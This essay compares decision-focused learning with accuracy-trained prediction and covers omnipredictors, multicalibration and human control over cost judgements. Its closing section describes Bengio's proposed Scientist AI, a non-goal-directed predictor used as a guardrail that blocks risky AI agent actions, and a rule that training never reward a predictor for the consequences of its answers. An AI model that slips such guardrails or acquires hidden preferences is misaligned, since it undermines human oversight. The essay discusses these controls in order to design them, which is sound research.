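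Even trial data may be too limited for predicting benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials to compare choosing whom to help by predicted need with choosing by predicted benefit. Choosing by benefit was significantly better in only one trial, which tested smaller school classes. It also looked better in a job-training trial, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the other three, the two methods were hard to tell apart. Sharma and Wilder conclude that most of the trials had too little data, or too little information about each person, to predict who would benefit.

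To see what better predictions might achieve, they also ranked people using their actual outcomes. Choosing by predicted benefit then did better in all five trials, and usually remained better unless policymakers gave much more weight to high-risk people. But part of this advantage came from using the same outcomes for both the ranking and the evaluation.

The job-training trial also suggests that people with different values may not agree on whom to help. On average, people at higher risk gained about as much from the training as people at lower risk. The neediest people and those who would benefit most would therefore often be different people, and accurate predictions would clarify the conflict between prioritising need and prioritising benefit without removing it.

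### Values in the outcomes and the errors

According to Zezulka and Genin, Vredenburgh holds that algorithms always involve values, so accuracy can never be the only standard for judging them. The choice of which outcome to predict supports this view. The Swiss study counted people as long-term unemployed if they were out of work for 12 months after their programme began, while another study of the same records counted from the day they registered. Neither measure would help a caseworker who cares mostly about wages, or about whether a job leaves time for childcare. Predictions are discourse-supportive only if they cover the outcomes that the people in the dispute care about, so someone has to ask those people which outcomes matter to them before training the model.

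Zezulka and Genin reply only that judging counterfactual predictions purely on accuracy is much less dangerous than judging forecasts that way, because forecasts make the results of past policies look inevitable. They admit that counterfactual predictions usually cover only interventions that someone has already tried.

Values also affect how a model makes its errors. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that they enter through design choices inside machine learning as well as through the data and the decisions. A model that predicts two outcomes for each person has more ways to be wrong than an ordinary forecast. Suppose that Wallace's true risks are 80% and 61%, and that two limited models give these estimates:

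| | Without training | With training | Gain from training | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 61% | 19 points | – |
| Model 1 | 70% | 51% | 19 points | 200 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 81 |

Model 2 has the smaller squared error, and it suits the doves because it predicts exactly how badly off Wallace would be without training. The hawks need to know how much he would gain, so Model 1 suits them better. Choosing between the models by squared error would therefore favour the doves here. A flexible model with enough data would predict both correctly.

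The maternal-health trial in India suggests that an agency may make worse decisions if it trains its model for accuracy so that people can debate the predictions. Both networks in the trial made counterfactual predictions, and the less accurate one led to better decisions. Counterfactual prediction and decision-focused learning can therefore be used together, because the first determines what to predict and the second determines which errors to reduce.

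### Comparing the lists with a third model

The agency could use decision-trained systems to make the lists and a separate model to evaluate them. Zezulka and Genin are right that the hawks' system can't be trusted to predict the results of the doves' list. But the separate model can estimate how well both lists, and any compromise between them, would meet each side's goals. Zezulka and Genin's Swiss simulation compared two rules in a similar way.

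Such a model doesn't have to be accurate about each person. Sharma and Wilder evaluated their policies with a method that starts from a model's predictions and corrects them using what happened. Suppose that half the people in a trial got training, and that the model predicts an income of $10,000 for one of them with training and $9,000 without. She got the training and earned $12,000. The method divides the $2,000 error by her 0.5 chance of being trained and adds the result to the prediction:

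$10,000 + $2,000/0.5 = $14,000

Her estimated gain is therefore $14,000 − $9,000 = $5,000. This figure is very unreliable for one person, but the average of such figures over many people is accurate even if the model is poor, as long as the chances of being trained are correct. In a randomised trial these chances are known.

This considerably weakens the argument about policymakers. If the service has trial data on similar workers, hawks and doves can estimate what each would lose by accepting the other's list. Zezulka and Genin could correctly reply that all the information for the debate would then come from the third model, but the service could still use decision-trained systems to choose people if those systems chose better.

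Harry and Doris would get much less help from the third model, because an average gain for a hundred people doesn't tell them whether Wallace would benefit. They need accurate predictions for one person, which are the hardest to make and to check. Caseworkers may also ignore the predictions they get. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool that recommended the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, but the study doesn't show how they would have responded to a pair of risks they could discuss instead of a recommendation.

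Zezulka and Genin's main theoretical support comes from Kim and Perdomo, who proved that a single model can lead to nearly the best decisions for many goals, even contradictory ones. They showed how to train such a model on data from randomly assigned decisions, given a set of goals and a class of decision rules to compare against. The guarantee covers average results across a population, so the model could still be wrong about an individual such as Wallace.

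## Whether one predictor can serve many value judgements

Kim and Perdomo's proof builds on *omniprediction*, which means training one predictor that many people can later combine with their own judgement of how bad each mistake is. Omniprediction is the strongest technical reply to the argument that a limited predictor has to favour some users over others. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021), using medical examples. A prediction of whether someone has an infectious disease may help decide whether they can go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and a mistake does far more harm in the nursing home. Future treatments may also have risks and benefits that nobody can foresee when the predictor is trained.

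### The definition

An omnipredictor involves four things:

- a predictor f, which gives each case x a probability f(x)
- a family of losses L, in which each loss ℓ(t, y) is the cost of action t when the outcome is y
- a *reference class* C of rules, each of which chooses an action directly from x
- a post-processing function a_ℓ for each loss, which turns a probability into an action

The predictor f is an omnipredictor for L and C if, for every loss ℓ in L,

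average of ℓ(a_ℓ(f(x)), y) ≤ (lowest average of ℓ(c(x), y) for any rule c in C) + ε

where ε is a small allowance for error. For a doctor with cost ratio k, post-processing is the familiar instruction to treat when f(x) is above 1/(1 + k), and it needs no further data.

The right-hand side may use a different rule for each loss, so a single predictor is compared with rules tailored to each user. If C contains every rule that decision-focused learning could produce with a given kind of model, the omnipredictor does nearly as well as the best of them at every cost ratio in the family. Training over a range of preferences has a similar aim but no such guarantee.

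The true probabilities meet this definition for every loss and every reference class, with ε = 0, because anyone who knows them can choose the best action in every case. But nobody can learn the true probabilities from a limited sample if most patients have a combination of features that appears only once. Gopalan and colleagues showed that much less is enough, because the predictor only has to lead to decisions as good as those made by the rules in C.

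### Multicalibration

The property they used comes from research on fairness. Ordinary calibration averages over everyone with the same forecast. Among patients with a forecast risk of 0.3, half could have a true risk of 0.5 because they are old and half a true risk of 0.1 because they are young. *Multicalibration* rules out such patterns for a chosen class of functions. For every forecast value v and every function c in the class, it requires that

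average of c(x) × (y − v) = 0, over the cases with forecast v

where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. If c is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary calibration. If c is 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else, it is calibration among patients over 60. The function can also be a number such as age. Age must then have zero covariance with illness among patients who have the same forecast, which means that no straight-line trend with age remains.

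The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose 100 patients have a forecast of 0.3, so 30 of them are ill, and a rule in the class would treat some of the 100. Multicalibration means that the rule treats the same share of the ill as of the healthy, say 40%. For a doctor who considers a missed case 4 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, the rule's loss is 28 for unneeded treatments plus 18 × 4 = 72 for missed cases, or 100 in total. Treating everyone has a loss of 70, and treating nobody has a loss of 120. The rule does no better than choosing 40 patients at random, which can't beat both treating everyone and treating nobody. Post-processing picks whichever of those two has the lower loss. The same argument works for every forecast value and every ratio of harms.

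If the action is a quantity such as a dose, the argument holds only if the loss is *convex*, meaning that replacing several doses with their average never raises the average loss for patients with the same outcome. The rule's doses can then be replaced with two averages, one among the ill and one among the healthy, without raising the loss. Multicalibration makes these averages equal, so the rule is no better than giving that average dose to everyone with that forecast, and post-processing chooses the best single dose. In practice the covariances are only close to zero. If their average size is at most α, and B is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the action, the omnipredictor's extra loss is at most about 2αB.

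The training procedure divides the cases into sets and predicts the observed share of positive outcomes in each set. It then looks for a function in the class that still varies with the outcome inside a set, and if it finds one, uses it to divide the cases further. None of these steps minimises any user's loss. The search for a function needs only a weak learning method, such as one that finds a rule with 51% accuracy whenever some rule in the class has 70% accuracy.

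### The three-group clinic

The clinic's three groups of patients have true risks of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80. Suppose the class contains only a constant and the group label x. If a calibrated predictor gives two or more groups the same forecast, x still varies with illness among them:

| Groups with the same forecast | Calibrated forecast | Covariance of x with illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
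| 1 and 2 | 0.475 | 0.1625 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| all three | 0.35 | 0.233 |

None of these covariances is zero, so exact multicalibration requires a separate forecast for each group. The calibrated forecasts are then 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80, which suit a doctor with any cost ratio.

The clinic gets this guarantee by not using a straight line, which cannot pass through all three risks. An omnipredictor often has to be more complicated than the rules it is compared with. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and a risk of x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A doctor with a cost ratio of 1 should treat when x₁ is greater than x₂, and one with a cost ratio of 4 should treat when x₁ is greater than a quarter of x₂. These boundaries are straight lines with different slopes, but a single weighted sum of the measurements can produce only parallel boundaries, even after recalibration.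 An omnipredictor for this class comes close to the lowest possible loss at every cost ratio, but it is not a weighted sum.

This is also why omniprediction does not contradict Buja and colleagues, who proved that when all the models have the same limited form, a shared model cannot beat separate models trained for each threshold. With dozens of features instead of one, a multicalibrated predictor could be a large set of branching rules, which would be of little use to a clinic that wants a formula doctors can check by hand.

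### Simulated patients

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) found a more direct way to achieve omniprediction in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*. They compare the real population with a simulated population of the same patients, in which someone with a forecast of 0.3 falls ill with a probability of exactly 0.3. The forecasts are the true probabilities there, so acting on them is at least as good as following any rule. This conclusion carries over to the real population if the average loss from acting on the forecasts is about the same in both populations, and so is the average loss from following each rule in the reference class. They call this condition *loss outcome indistinguishability*. If no average differs by more than ε between the two populations, the omnipredictor's extra loss is at most 2ε.

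If a predictor is calibrated, the average loss from acting on its forecasts can be computed correctly from the forecasts themselves. For the same to hold for the rules, the predictor also needs *multiaccuracy*, which requires its errors to average zero when weighted by each function in a class. Unlike multicalibration, which requires this at each forecast value, multiaccuracy requires it only over the whole population.

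The functions to check come from the losses and the rules. If a patient turns out to be ill instead of healthy, the cost rises by k under a rule that withholds treatment and falls by 1 under a rule that treats. Writing c(x) = 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, the change is

k − (k + 1) × c(x)

For every k, this is a constant plus a multiple of the rule, so multiaccuracy for a constant and the rules covers every cost ratio. It requires the forecasts to add up to the right number of ill patients, both overall and among the patients each rule would treat.

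The clinic's least-squares line meets part of this standard. Its forecasts of 0.00, 0.35 and 0.70 are too low by 0.10 for group 0, too high by 0.20 for group 1 and too low by 0.10 for group 2. These errors sum to zero, both on their own and when each is multiplied by x, so the line is multiaccurate for x. It is not calibrated, and it also fails for the rule "treat groups 1 and 2", because it predicts an average risk of 0.525 for those patients when the true average is 0.475. Recalibration would fix both problems, since each group has a different forecast, which the clinic can replace with that group's observed risk.

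With many features, recalibrating once may not be enough, because it can disturb multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues therefore alternate between recalibrating and correcting for multiaccuracy. Each correction reduces the squared error, which limits the number of corrections. Their procedure runs the weak learner far fewer times than training for multicalibration does. It can also cover nonconvex losses, though training may then require checking a richer class of functions.

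### Sample requirements

The early methods needed impractical amounts of data. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) estimate that the 2023 procedure needs about 1/ε¹⁰ cases, where ε is the allowed extra loss. Their own method needs about d/ε², where d measures the complexity of the functions derived from the losses and rules. Training for one loss also requires a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², so serving a whole family of users need not take much more data.

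| Task | Cases needed, as ε shrinks | Increase needed to halve ε |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction, 2023 method | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Omniprediction, 2025 method | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Omniprediction, 2025 method with less computation | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times |

The figures ignore logarithmic factors and the complexity of the class. The multicalibration and ordinary calibration rows come from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), which proves that no method can do substantially better when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, multicalibration also needs only about 1/ε² cases.

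Omniprediction can be easier to achieve than multicalibration because it tolerates more errors. Okoroafor and colleagues replace ordinary calibration with *proper calibration*, which requires that, for every threshold, errors cancel out among all the forecasts above it and among all those below it, rather than at each forecast value. This is enough because, as Schervish showed, proper scoring rules are weighted sums over thresholds.

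The 2025 method chooses at random among several predictors for each forecast, so two identical patients can get different risks. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this complicates audits and fits badly with the aim of treating people fairly. Fixing the random choices in advance does not always preserve calibration. Suppose half the patients are of a type that never falls ill and half are of a type that always does. A predictor gives the healthy type a risk of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the ill type. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since a third of the patients given 1/3 are ill and two thirds of those given 2/3 are. But if each type always gets the same one of these two numbers, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

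Noarov and Roth solve this by using the training data to limit the random choice. The more often a type of patient appears in the data, the narrower the range of possible forecasts around its observed risk. The training program can then fix one forecast for each patient with little error. The resulting predictor always gives identical patients the same forecast and needs about as much data as the randomised one.

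### Forecasts made one after another

These sample sizes assume that cases are drawn at random from a stable population. The task is harder for a forecaster who learns case by case and can assume nothing about how outcomes arise. Liu and colleagues' 2026 impossibility result covers all bounded proper scoring rules. They trace the difficulty to rules that jump at a threshold. Someone can choose the threshold after seeing the outcomes so that one of two simple predictors makes no mistakes, while the forecaster loses at least 1/12 per case on average.

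This affects doctors, because the decision loss for a single cost ratio has such a jump. But a clinic can avoid the problem by listing the possible thresholds in advance, say every whole percentage from 5% to 40%. For a finite list of bounded losses, the forecaster's total extra loss over T cases grows only like √T, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

Liu and colleagues give a method for *mixable* losses, a large class of proper losses that includes squared error and log loss. Its total extra loss grows like the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand times as many cases raises the total only about tenfold. They prove that no method can do better for the whole class. They also combine the known guarantees in one algorithm. For squared error and log loss, this algorithm's total extra loss compared with a finite set of predictors stays below a fixed limit, however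 many cases arrive.

### Recalibrating an existing predictor

A clinic may be able to get a more modest guarantee for its existing predictor. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues study how much a user could gain by adjusting forecasts before acting on them. No finite sample is enough to estimate the largest possible gain if every adjustment is allowed, but the estimate becomes feasible if adjustments must preserve the order of the forecasts.

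They also show that a common recalibration method works for many users at once. The *pool adjacent violators* algorithm sorts cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed risk falls as the forecast rises. With enough data, its output performs nearly as well on every proper loss as the best order-preserving adjustment of the original forecasts. But the guarantee only compares adjustments to the clinic's existing predictor, so it does not mean that recalibration can recover distinctions between patients that the predictor has lost.

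### Decision calibration

Even ordinary calibration becomes difficult when there are more than two outcomes. A model that classifies skin lesions may list a probability for each disease. Full calibration requires the diseases to occur in the stated proportions among all patients who get the same list. If each of ten probabilities can be high or low, there are already about a thousand possible lists, and each needs enough patients to check it.

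Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking predictions only for what a stated set of decision makers needs. A predictor has *decision calibration* for such a set if each member can use its predictions to calculate their average loss correctly before the outcomes are known, both for their own decisions and for those any other member would make from the same predictions. No member can therefore reduce their average loss by deciding as another member would.

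The clinic's least-squares line fails this test. A doctor with a cost ratio of 4 who trusts it would expect an average loss of 0.32 per patient, but the true figure is 0.48. Forecasting the average risk of 0.35 for everyone passes. The doctor then treats every patient and correctly expects an average loss of 0.65, though knowing the true risks would reduce it to 0.40. Decision calibration makes predictions reliable but not necessarily informative. Unlike omniprediction, it does not compare the doctor's decisions with rules that use other facts about the patient.

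Decision calibration lets the provider advertise which losses the predictor supports, so users can check whether theirs is on the list. If the number of possible actions is limited, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, whereas full calibration needs exponentially more data as outcomes are added. In tests on skin lesions and everyday images, Zhao and colleagues' method led to better decisions than other recalibration methods. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can be computationally intractable even when users choose between only two actions.

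### Limits of the guarantee

An omnipredictor can be useless if the reference class is poor. Gopalan and colleagues' 2021 paper gives an example with three yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent. The outcome occurs when the number of features present is even. No single feature is correlated with the outcome, so forecasting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the features. Acting on that forecast is wrong half the time, while the simple rule "predict the outcome if at least two features are present" is wrong only a quarter of the time.

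That rule applies a threshold to a weighted sum, as a doctor does with a risk formula. Multicalibration for the weighted sums therefore does not guarantee that a predictor will match a decision-trained formula once doctors apply their thresholds. For that guarantee, the class has to include the resulting treatment rules, which makes training harder. Checking a finished predictor can also be hard. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating the multicalibration error can be NP-hard even when finding the best rule in the class is easy. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems.

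The guarantee also concerns averages over the population. To protect particular groups, the training program has to include in the class rules that apply only to those groups, so whoever chooses the class influences who gets a useful guarantee. The clinic can then give older patients a different cost ratio and still have a guarantee for them. But the bound on the extra loss loosens in inverse proportion to the group's size, so it is about a hundred times looser for a group that makes up 1% of patients.

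Most of these results are for yes-or-no outcomes, where one probability describes all the uncertainty about a case. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shop that sells an item for $1 and pays a wholesale price that changes daily. When the wholesale price is 20 cents, the shop should stock enough to meet demand 80% of the time, and when it is 50 cents, half the time. As in the stocking example from Liu's tutorial, a forecast of average demand is not enough, so the predictor has to give several numbers that describe the spread of demand.

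"Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions" shows that a predictor can serve all convex losses that do not change too steeply, with error ε, by giving about 1/ε^(2/3) numbers, compared with 1/ε for a simple list of probabilities. With an error of 0.001, that is roughly 100 numbers instead of 1,000. But the method's running time grows exponentially with how many numbers the predictor gives, because they must be calibrated in combination. If each number can take ten values, three numbers have a thousand combinations and 40 have 10⁴⁰. A routing problem with 40 uncertain travel times could present the same difficulty, and problems of this kind are among the main uses of decision-focused learning.

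Omniprediction also leaves the user to decide how bad each kind of error is, and it cannot help someone who cares about an outcome the model does not predict.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare omnipredictors or decision-calibrated predictors with decision-focused learning on the same tasks, and it is unclear from the theory which would do better in practice. The theoretical guarantees allow an extra loss of ε, which with a few hundred records could be larger than the whole gain from decision-focused learning. But an omnipredictor may also do better than its guarantee, since it can take a more flexible form than the rules in its reference class.

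Predicting whether ovarian tumours are malignant would be a suitable test, because the outcome is yes or no and clinicians' thresholds range from 5% to 40%. Researchers could train a separate decision-focused model for each threshold and compare these models with one omnipredictor trained on the same records. They should also include an ordinary flexible model trained with log loss, since it might work well enough at every threshold to make both methods unnecessary.

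## When building costs into a predictor is compatible with human control

Controlling the value judgements in a decision means being able to set the costs, see which costs are in force, change them in time for the decisions they affect, and contest them. A person may have some of these abilities without the others. A doctor may know that the hospital's software uses a cost ratio of 4 but be unable to change it. A jobseeker may have a right of appeal but never learn what costs the employment service used.

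A two-stage pipeline makes the four easier to provide, which is the basis of the main argument against decision-focused learning. But it does not guarantee any of them, since an engineer can fix the threshold in software that shows the doctor only "treat" or "do not treat".

### The argument that people lose control

1. People control the value judgements in a decision only if they can set, see, change and contest the costs.
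2. Decision-focused learning fixes the costs before training, so the people who later use the predictor or suffer from its errors do not set them.
3. The finished predictions do not show which costs shaped them.
4. Nobody can change those costs without retraining the predictor.
5. People cannot contest costs that they can neither see nor change.
6. If engineers train the predictor only for accuracy, people can weigh the outcomes themselves at each decision.
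7. Therefore decision-focused learning takes away control that a two-stage pipeline would leave with people.

Many patients ask their doctor to decide and don't lose control by doing so, because they have chosen whose judgement to rely on and can take the decision back. This is an indirect way of setting and changing the costs, so their example doesn't show that control requires less than that.

People can also exercise control earlier, by choosing the loss function. A hospital board that agrees on a cost ratio after hearing from patients may give it more thought than a tired doctor would. This is a good objection if the board can foresee the cases and is entitled to decide for the people affected, but it doesn't help a patient whose priorities the board never considered.

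The costs are still explicit in the solver's objective, where a doctor can read the number 4, even if they are not visible in the predictions. This is reassuring only if engineers trained the predictor with the same number. They could guard against a mismatch by storing the training costs with the model and making the software reject any other costs.

A patient in a consulting room can't wait for a model to be retrained. Even if the computing takes only a minute, someone has to get permission to change the model and then test the new version.

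People can sometimes contest a decision without knowing the costs behind it. A jobseeker could show, for example, that the service keeps refusing training to people who care for relatives. But she would need to know the costs to argue that they, rather than the forecasts, are wrong.

People often don't weigh outcomes well, although the sixth premise assumes they do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that human judgement has biases, and leave open whether better predictions would counter them or make them worse. The clinicians whose thresholds for ovarian surgery ranged from 5% to 40% may have had different values, but some of the spread could come from habit or training. A fixed cost ratio would treat patients with the same risk alike, even when they wanted different things.

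The argument is therefore strongest where people need to weigh a case in a way that nobody could have settled beforehand.

### Judgement takes work

Most decision theory assumes that people already know how much they value each outcome. Agrawal and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2019 chapter. They define judgement as the process of working out what each action is worth in each situation, and assume it takes time and effort.

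In their model, a person chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one. There are two possible situations, and the person has to think about each one to find out whether the risky action is worth taking there. Suppose the two situations are equally likely and the safe action pays 10. In each situation, the risky action is equally likely to pay 20 or 0. Someone who knows nothing more can expect 10 from either action.

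If thinking takes no effort but there is no prediction, the person can work out the payoffs in both situations before choosing. The risky action is good in both a quarter of the time, so the average payoff rises to 12.5. If a machine first predicts which situation has arisen, the person needs to think about only that one. The risky action is good there half the time, so the average payoff is 15.

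Thinking usually takes time. Suppose each attempt to work out a payoff succeeds half the time, and each failure delays the decision and reduces its value by 10%. The person can then get an average payoff of about 13.6 with a prediction, but only 11.4 without one. Part of the benefit of prediction is that the person doesn't have to think about situations that don't arise.

Decision-focused learning gives up this benefit because training needs a cost for every action in every outcome. If there are a thousand kinds of case, someone has to work out the costs for all of them in advance or enter rough guesses. Those guesses then shape what the predictor learns. If someone later thinks harder about a real case and revises its costs, the predictor may be least accurate on the outcomes that matter most under the revised costs.

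Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, agrees that the usual assumption of known payoffs is highly unrealistic, and gives university admissions as an example. A university can train a model to predict applicants' grades, but it doesn't know how much admitting people with high grades contributes to its long-term goals, such as producing ethical and inspiring graduates. Prat argues that analysing more data cannot answer this question.

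In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues suppose that a risky action may have a hidden cost or benefit that nobody could describe in advance. For example, a doctor might learn during a consultation that a patient is the only carer for a disabled husband, which makes a hospital stay much worse for her than the standard cost ratio implies. They prove that better prediction makes it more valuable to notice hidden costs and less valuable to notice hidden benefits, because good predictions encourage people to take risky actions, and the most useful thing a person can then do is notice a reason not to.

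People can still fix the costs of routine decisions in advance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines could handle the most common situations, because people already know the best action in each. Machines could also handle the rarest, where prediction is too coarse to improve on a default. People would judge the situations in between. Decision-focused learning suits the common situations best, since their costs can be worked out once and used many times.

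Machines might also learn judgement by observing when people overrule them. Agrawal and colleagues expect this to work poorly for rare events and where privacy limits the data. They also note that workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training.

### Formal and real authority

Even if people keep the right to weigh every case, they may not use it. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which a machine has when its prediction fully determines what happens. They show that people can sensibly give machines real authority even over decisions that human input would improve.

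Because attention is limited, people can get better results by leaving some decisions to a machine, even decisions they could have improved. Suppose a doctor receives 100 recommendations a day, each with a hidden problem. Catching the problem is worth 10 units in each of 50 serious cases and 1 unit in each of 50 minor ones. If she reviews everything, she catches half the problems and gains 275 units. If she reviews only the serious cases, she catches 90% of their problems and gains 450 units. She should therefore leave the minor cases to the machine.

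In the model, people give up more kinds of decision as high-stakes cases become more common, because they need to concentrate on those cases. Better predictions can also lead people to give up more kinds of decision under certain conditions.

The two ways of training differ less when nobody reviews a case. An accuracy-trained predictor with a default threshold then applies fixed costs just as a decision-trained predictor does, so someone should choose those costs carefully in either system. But if a doctor later decides to review more cases, the accuracy-trained predictor can give her a risk estimate to weigh, while the decision-trained one may give her a number that is useful only for the decision she wants to reconsider.

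### What modellers and decision-makers owe each other

The people who build a predictor often work in a different department or company from the people who use it. *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2024) sets out the minimum information that each side must give the other. The decision-maker has to say which outcome to predict. The modeller has to supply a model that estimates the probability of that outcome, evidence of how well the model performs, and a way to calibrate its scores if they aren't already calibrated.

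If the decision-maker also wants fairness between groups, such as equal approval rates for loans, they must tell the modeller which groups to consider. The modeller must then supply a calibration function for each group and the distribution of predicted probabilities within it.

The decision-maker's costs are not on this list, because in a two-stage pipeline the modeller doesn't need them. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the example of a bank that makes a profit a on a repaid loan, loses b on a default and could earn c by investing the money elsewhere. It should lend if the probability of repayment is above

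(b + c)/(a + b)

If a is 10, b is 50 and c is 2, the threshold is about 87%. If the alternative investment starts to earn 5 instead of 2, the threshold rises to about 92%. The applicants are no less likely to repay, so an accurate predictor can stay the same.

Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that a modeller can ignore errors far from the threshold if the decision rule is settled. But the model has to work over the full range of probabilities if the rule is not fully specified, the modeller lacks some of the relevant numbers, or those numbers might change. Similarly, they argue that building fairness requirements into training can require the decision-maker to specify the rule first and give up some freedom to change it later.

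Decision-focused learning therefore requires more from both the decision-maker and the modeller. The decision-maker has to state the costs and constraints, and how far they might change while the predictor is in use. The modeller has to record this information with the model, state which decisions the model is for, and warn users if its outputs are not probabilities.

Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decision-maker responsible for the consequences of decisions. That responsibility is hard to justify if a supplier chose the costs without telling the decision-maker. In a short workshop version of *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, they mention that credit agencies might use banks' preferences in their models, which would make it hard to separate the modeler's role from the decision-maker's. A second bank that bought such a score could end up applying the first bank's preferences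 to its own customers.

The minimum list covers only what the two professionals owe each other. A borrower contesting a refusal would also need an explanation of the costs and someone with the authority to reconsider them.

### Four cases

Whether building costs into a predictor is acceptable depends mostly on whose costs they are, how stable they are, who reads its output and who bears the consequences of its errors.

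| Decision | Whose costs | How stable | Who reads the output | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse stock | the firm's | change with prices and contracts | ordering software | mostly the firm |
| A patient's choice of treatment | the patient's | can change during an illness | patient and doctor | the patient |
| Hospital triage | the hospital's, on behalf of all its patients | stable until beds run short | staff working quickly | patients |
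| Allocation of public services | disputed | change with policy | caseworkers, applicants and reviewers | mainly applicants |

**Warehouse stock** is the easiest case. In the earlier stocking example, each unit cost 2 to order and each missed sale cost 10, so the firm aimed to meet demand 80% of the time. If the supplier raises the price to 4, the target falls to 60%. The firm can see the change in its accounts and retrain the predictor overnight, and the managers who set the costs are also accountable for the losses. The main danger is someone in finance mistaking the stock forecast for expected sales.

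**A patient's choice of treatment** is nearly the opposite case. The two men considering a biopsy had the same 15% risk but cost ratios of 9 and 4, so a predictor trained for one could mislead the other. A hospital could train a separate model for every plausible ratio and let the patient choose among them. This would give him control over the biopsy decision, but he may also want to know his risk to plan his work or talk to his family. A predictor trained for accuracy, or an omnipredictor if one is available, is a better choice here.

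Hospital triage falls in between. Patients can't each set their own priority, and a shared cost ratio helps staff treat similar patients alike, so a hospital has good reason to settle the costs beforehand. Suppose it considers a missed emergency 19 times as bad as an unneeded admission, so it admits patients whose risk is above 5% and trains a predictor on the decision loss at that threshold. This may work well for years, until an epidemic fills the beds and the hospital can admit only some of the patients above the threshold. Staff then need to distinguish a 90% risk from a 6% risk, which training never required the predictor to do. The hospital should keep a second predictor that can rank these patients, and test it before an emergency.

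**Allocation of public services** has the weakest case for building in costs. Policymakers may still be arguing about the goal, and the applicants who bear most of the errors seldom choose the costs. People with different values also need predictions they can use to evaluate each other's proposals, as the dispute over training places showed. An agency could reasonably use a decision-trained system if it has a public mandate for a particular goal and keeps a separate model for evaluating alternatives. Even then, staff may find that the written goal omits something they care about, as they did in the maternal-health programme.

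These verdicts depend on the details of each case. If a warehouse stocks insulin, for instance, some of its errors can harm patients, so the firm's own profits are no longer an adequate measure of how bad an error is.

### Predictors that know more than their overseers

Oversight is easier when people can recognise a bad prediction. Suppose an experienced doctor would put a patient's risk at 30%, and a predictor that usually does better than the doctor puts it at 12%. The doctor can't tell from the number alone whether the predictor picked up something the doctor missed or made an error that didn't matter under its training costs.

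People can detect a consistent distortion by comparing predictions with outcomes, even if they could not have made better predictions themselves. If patients given a 12% risk really have a 10% risk, about 900 of them are enough for the gap to reach two standard errors. Rare events need far more data. If a predictor gives a risk of 2 in 10,000 when the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the same test needs about 40,000 cases. The test fails if the predictions change what happens, or if the outcomes take decades to appear.

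A calibration check also cannot reveal distinctions that the predictor has lost, so an overseer may never learn that a more informative prediction was possible.

### Scientist AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors want to keep values out of very capable predictors altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would answer questions by averaging over the plausible theories.

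They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else equal. By this definition, a classifier trained with log loss is not goal-directed, but one trained with artificially doubled weight on one class "does have a preference". The second classifier uses cost-weighted training, which distorts risk scores even with a flexible model and plentiful data.

The distinction Bengio and colleagues draw is reasonable for their ideal predictor, which log loss would not distort. But a misspecified model trained with log loss is not neutral, because its errors still favour some users.

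Scientist AI would leave value judgements to the people who use its predictions. It can be used as a *guardrail*, which estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is above a limit. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. A predictor could forecast the consequences, while people decide how much risk to accept. The paper also recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

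*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires that training never reward or penalise a predictor for the consequences of using its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Decision-focused learning appears to break this rule, because its loss is the cost of the decision that the predictor's answer would lead to. A defender could reply that the loss is computed from past records, so the predictor cannot lower it by changing the world. This makes decision-focused learning less worrying than training on live results, but it still selects predictors by what their answers would bring about.

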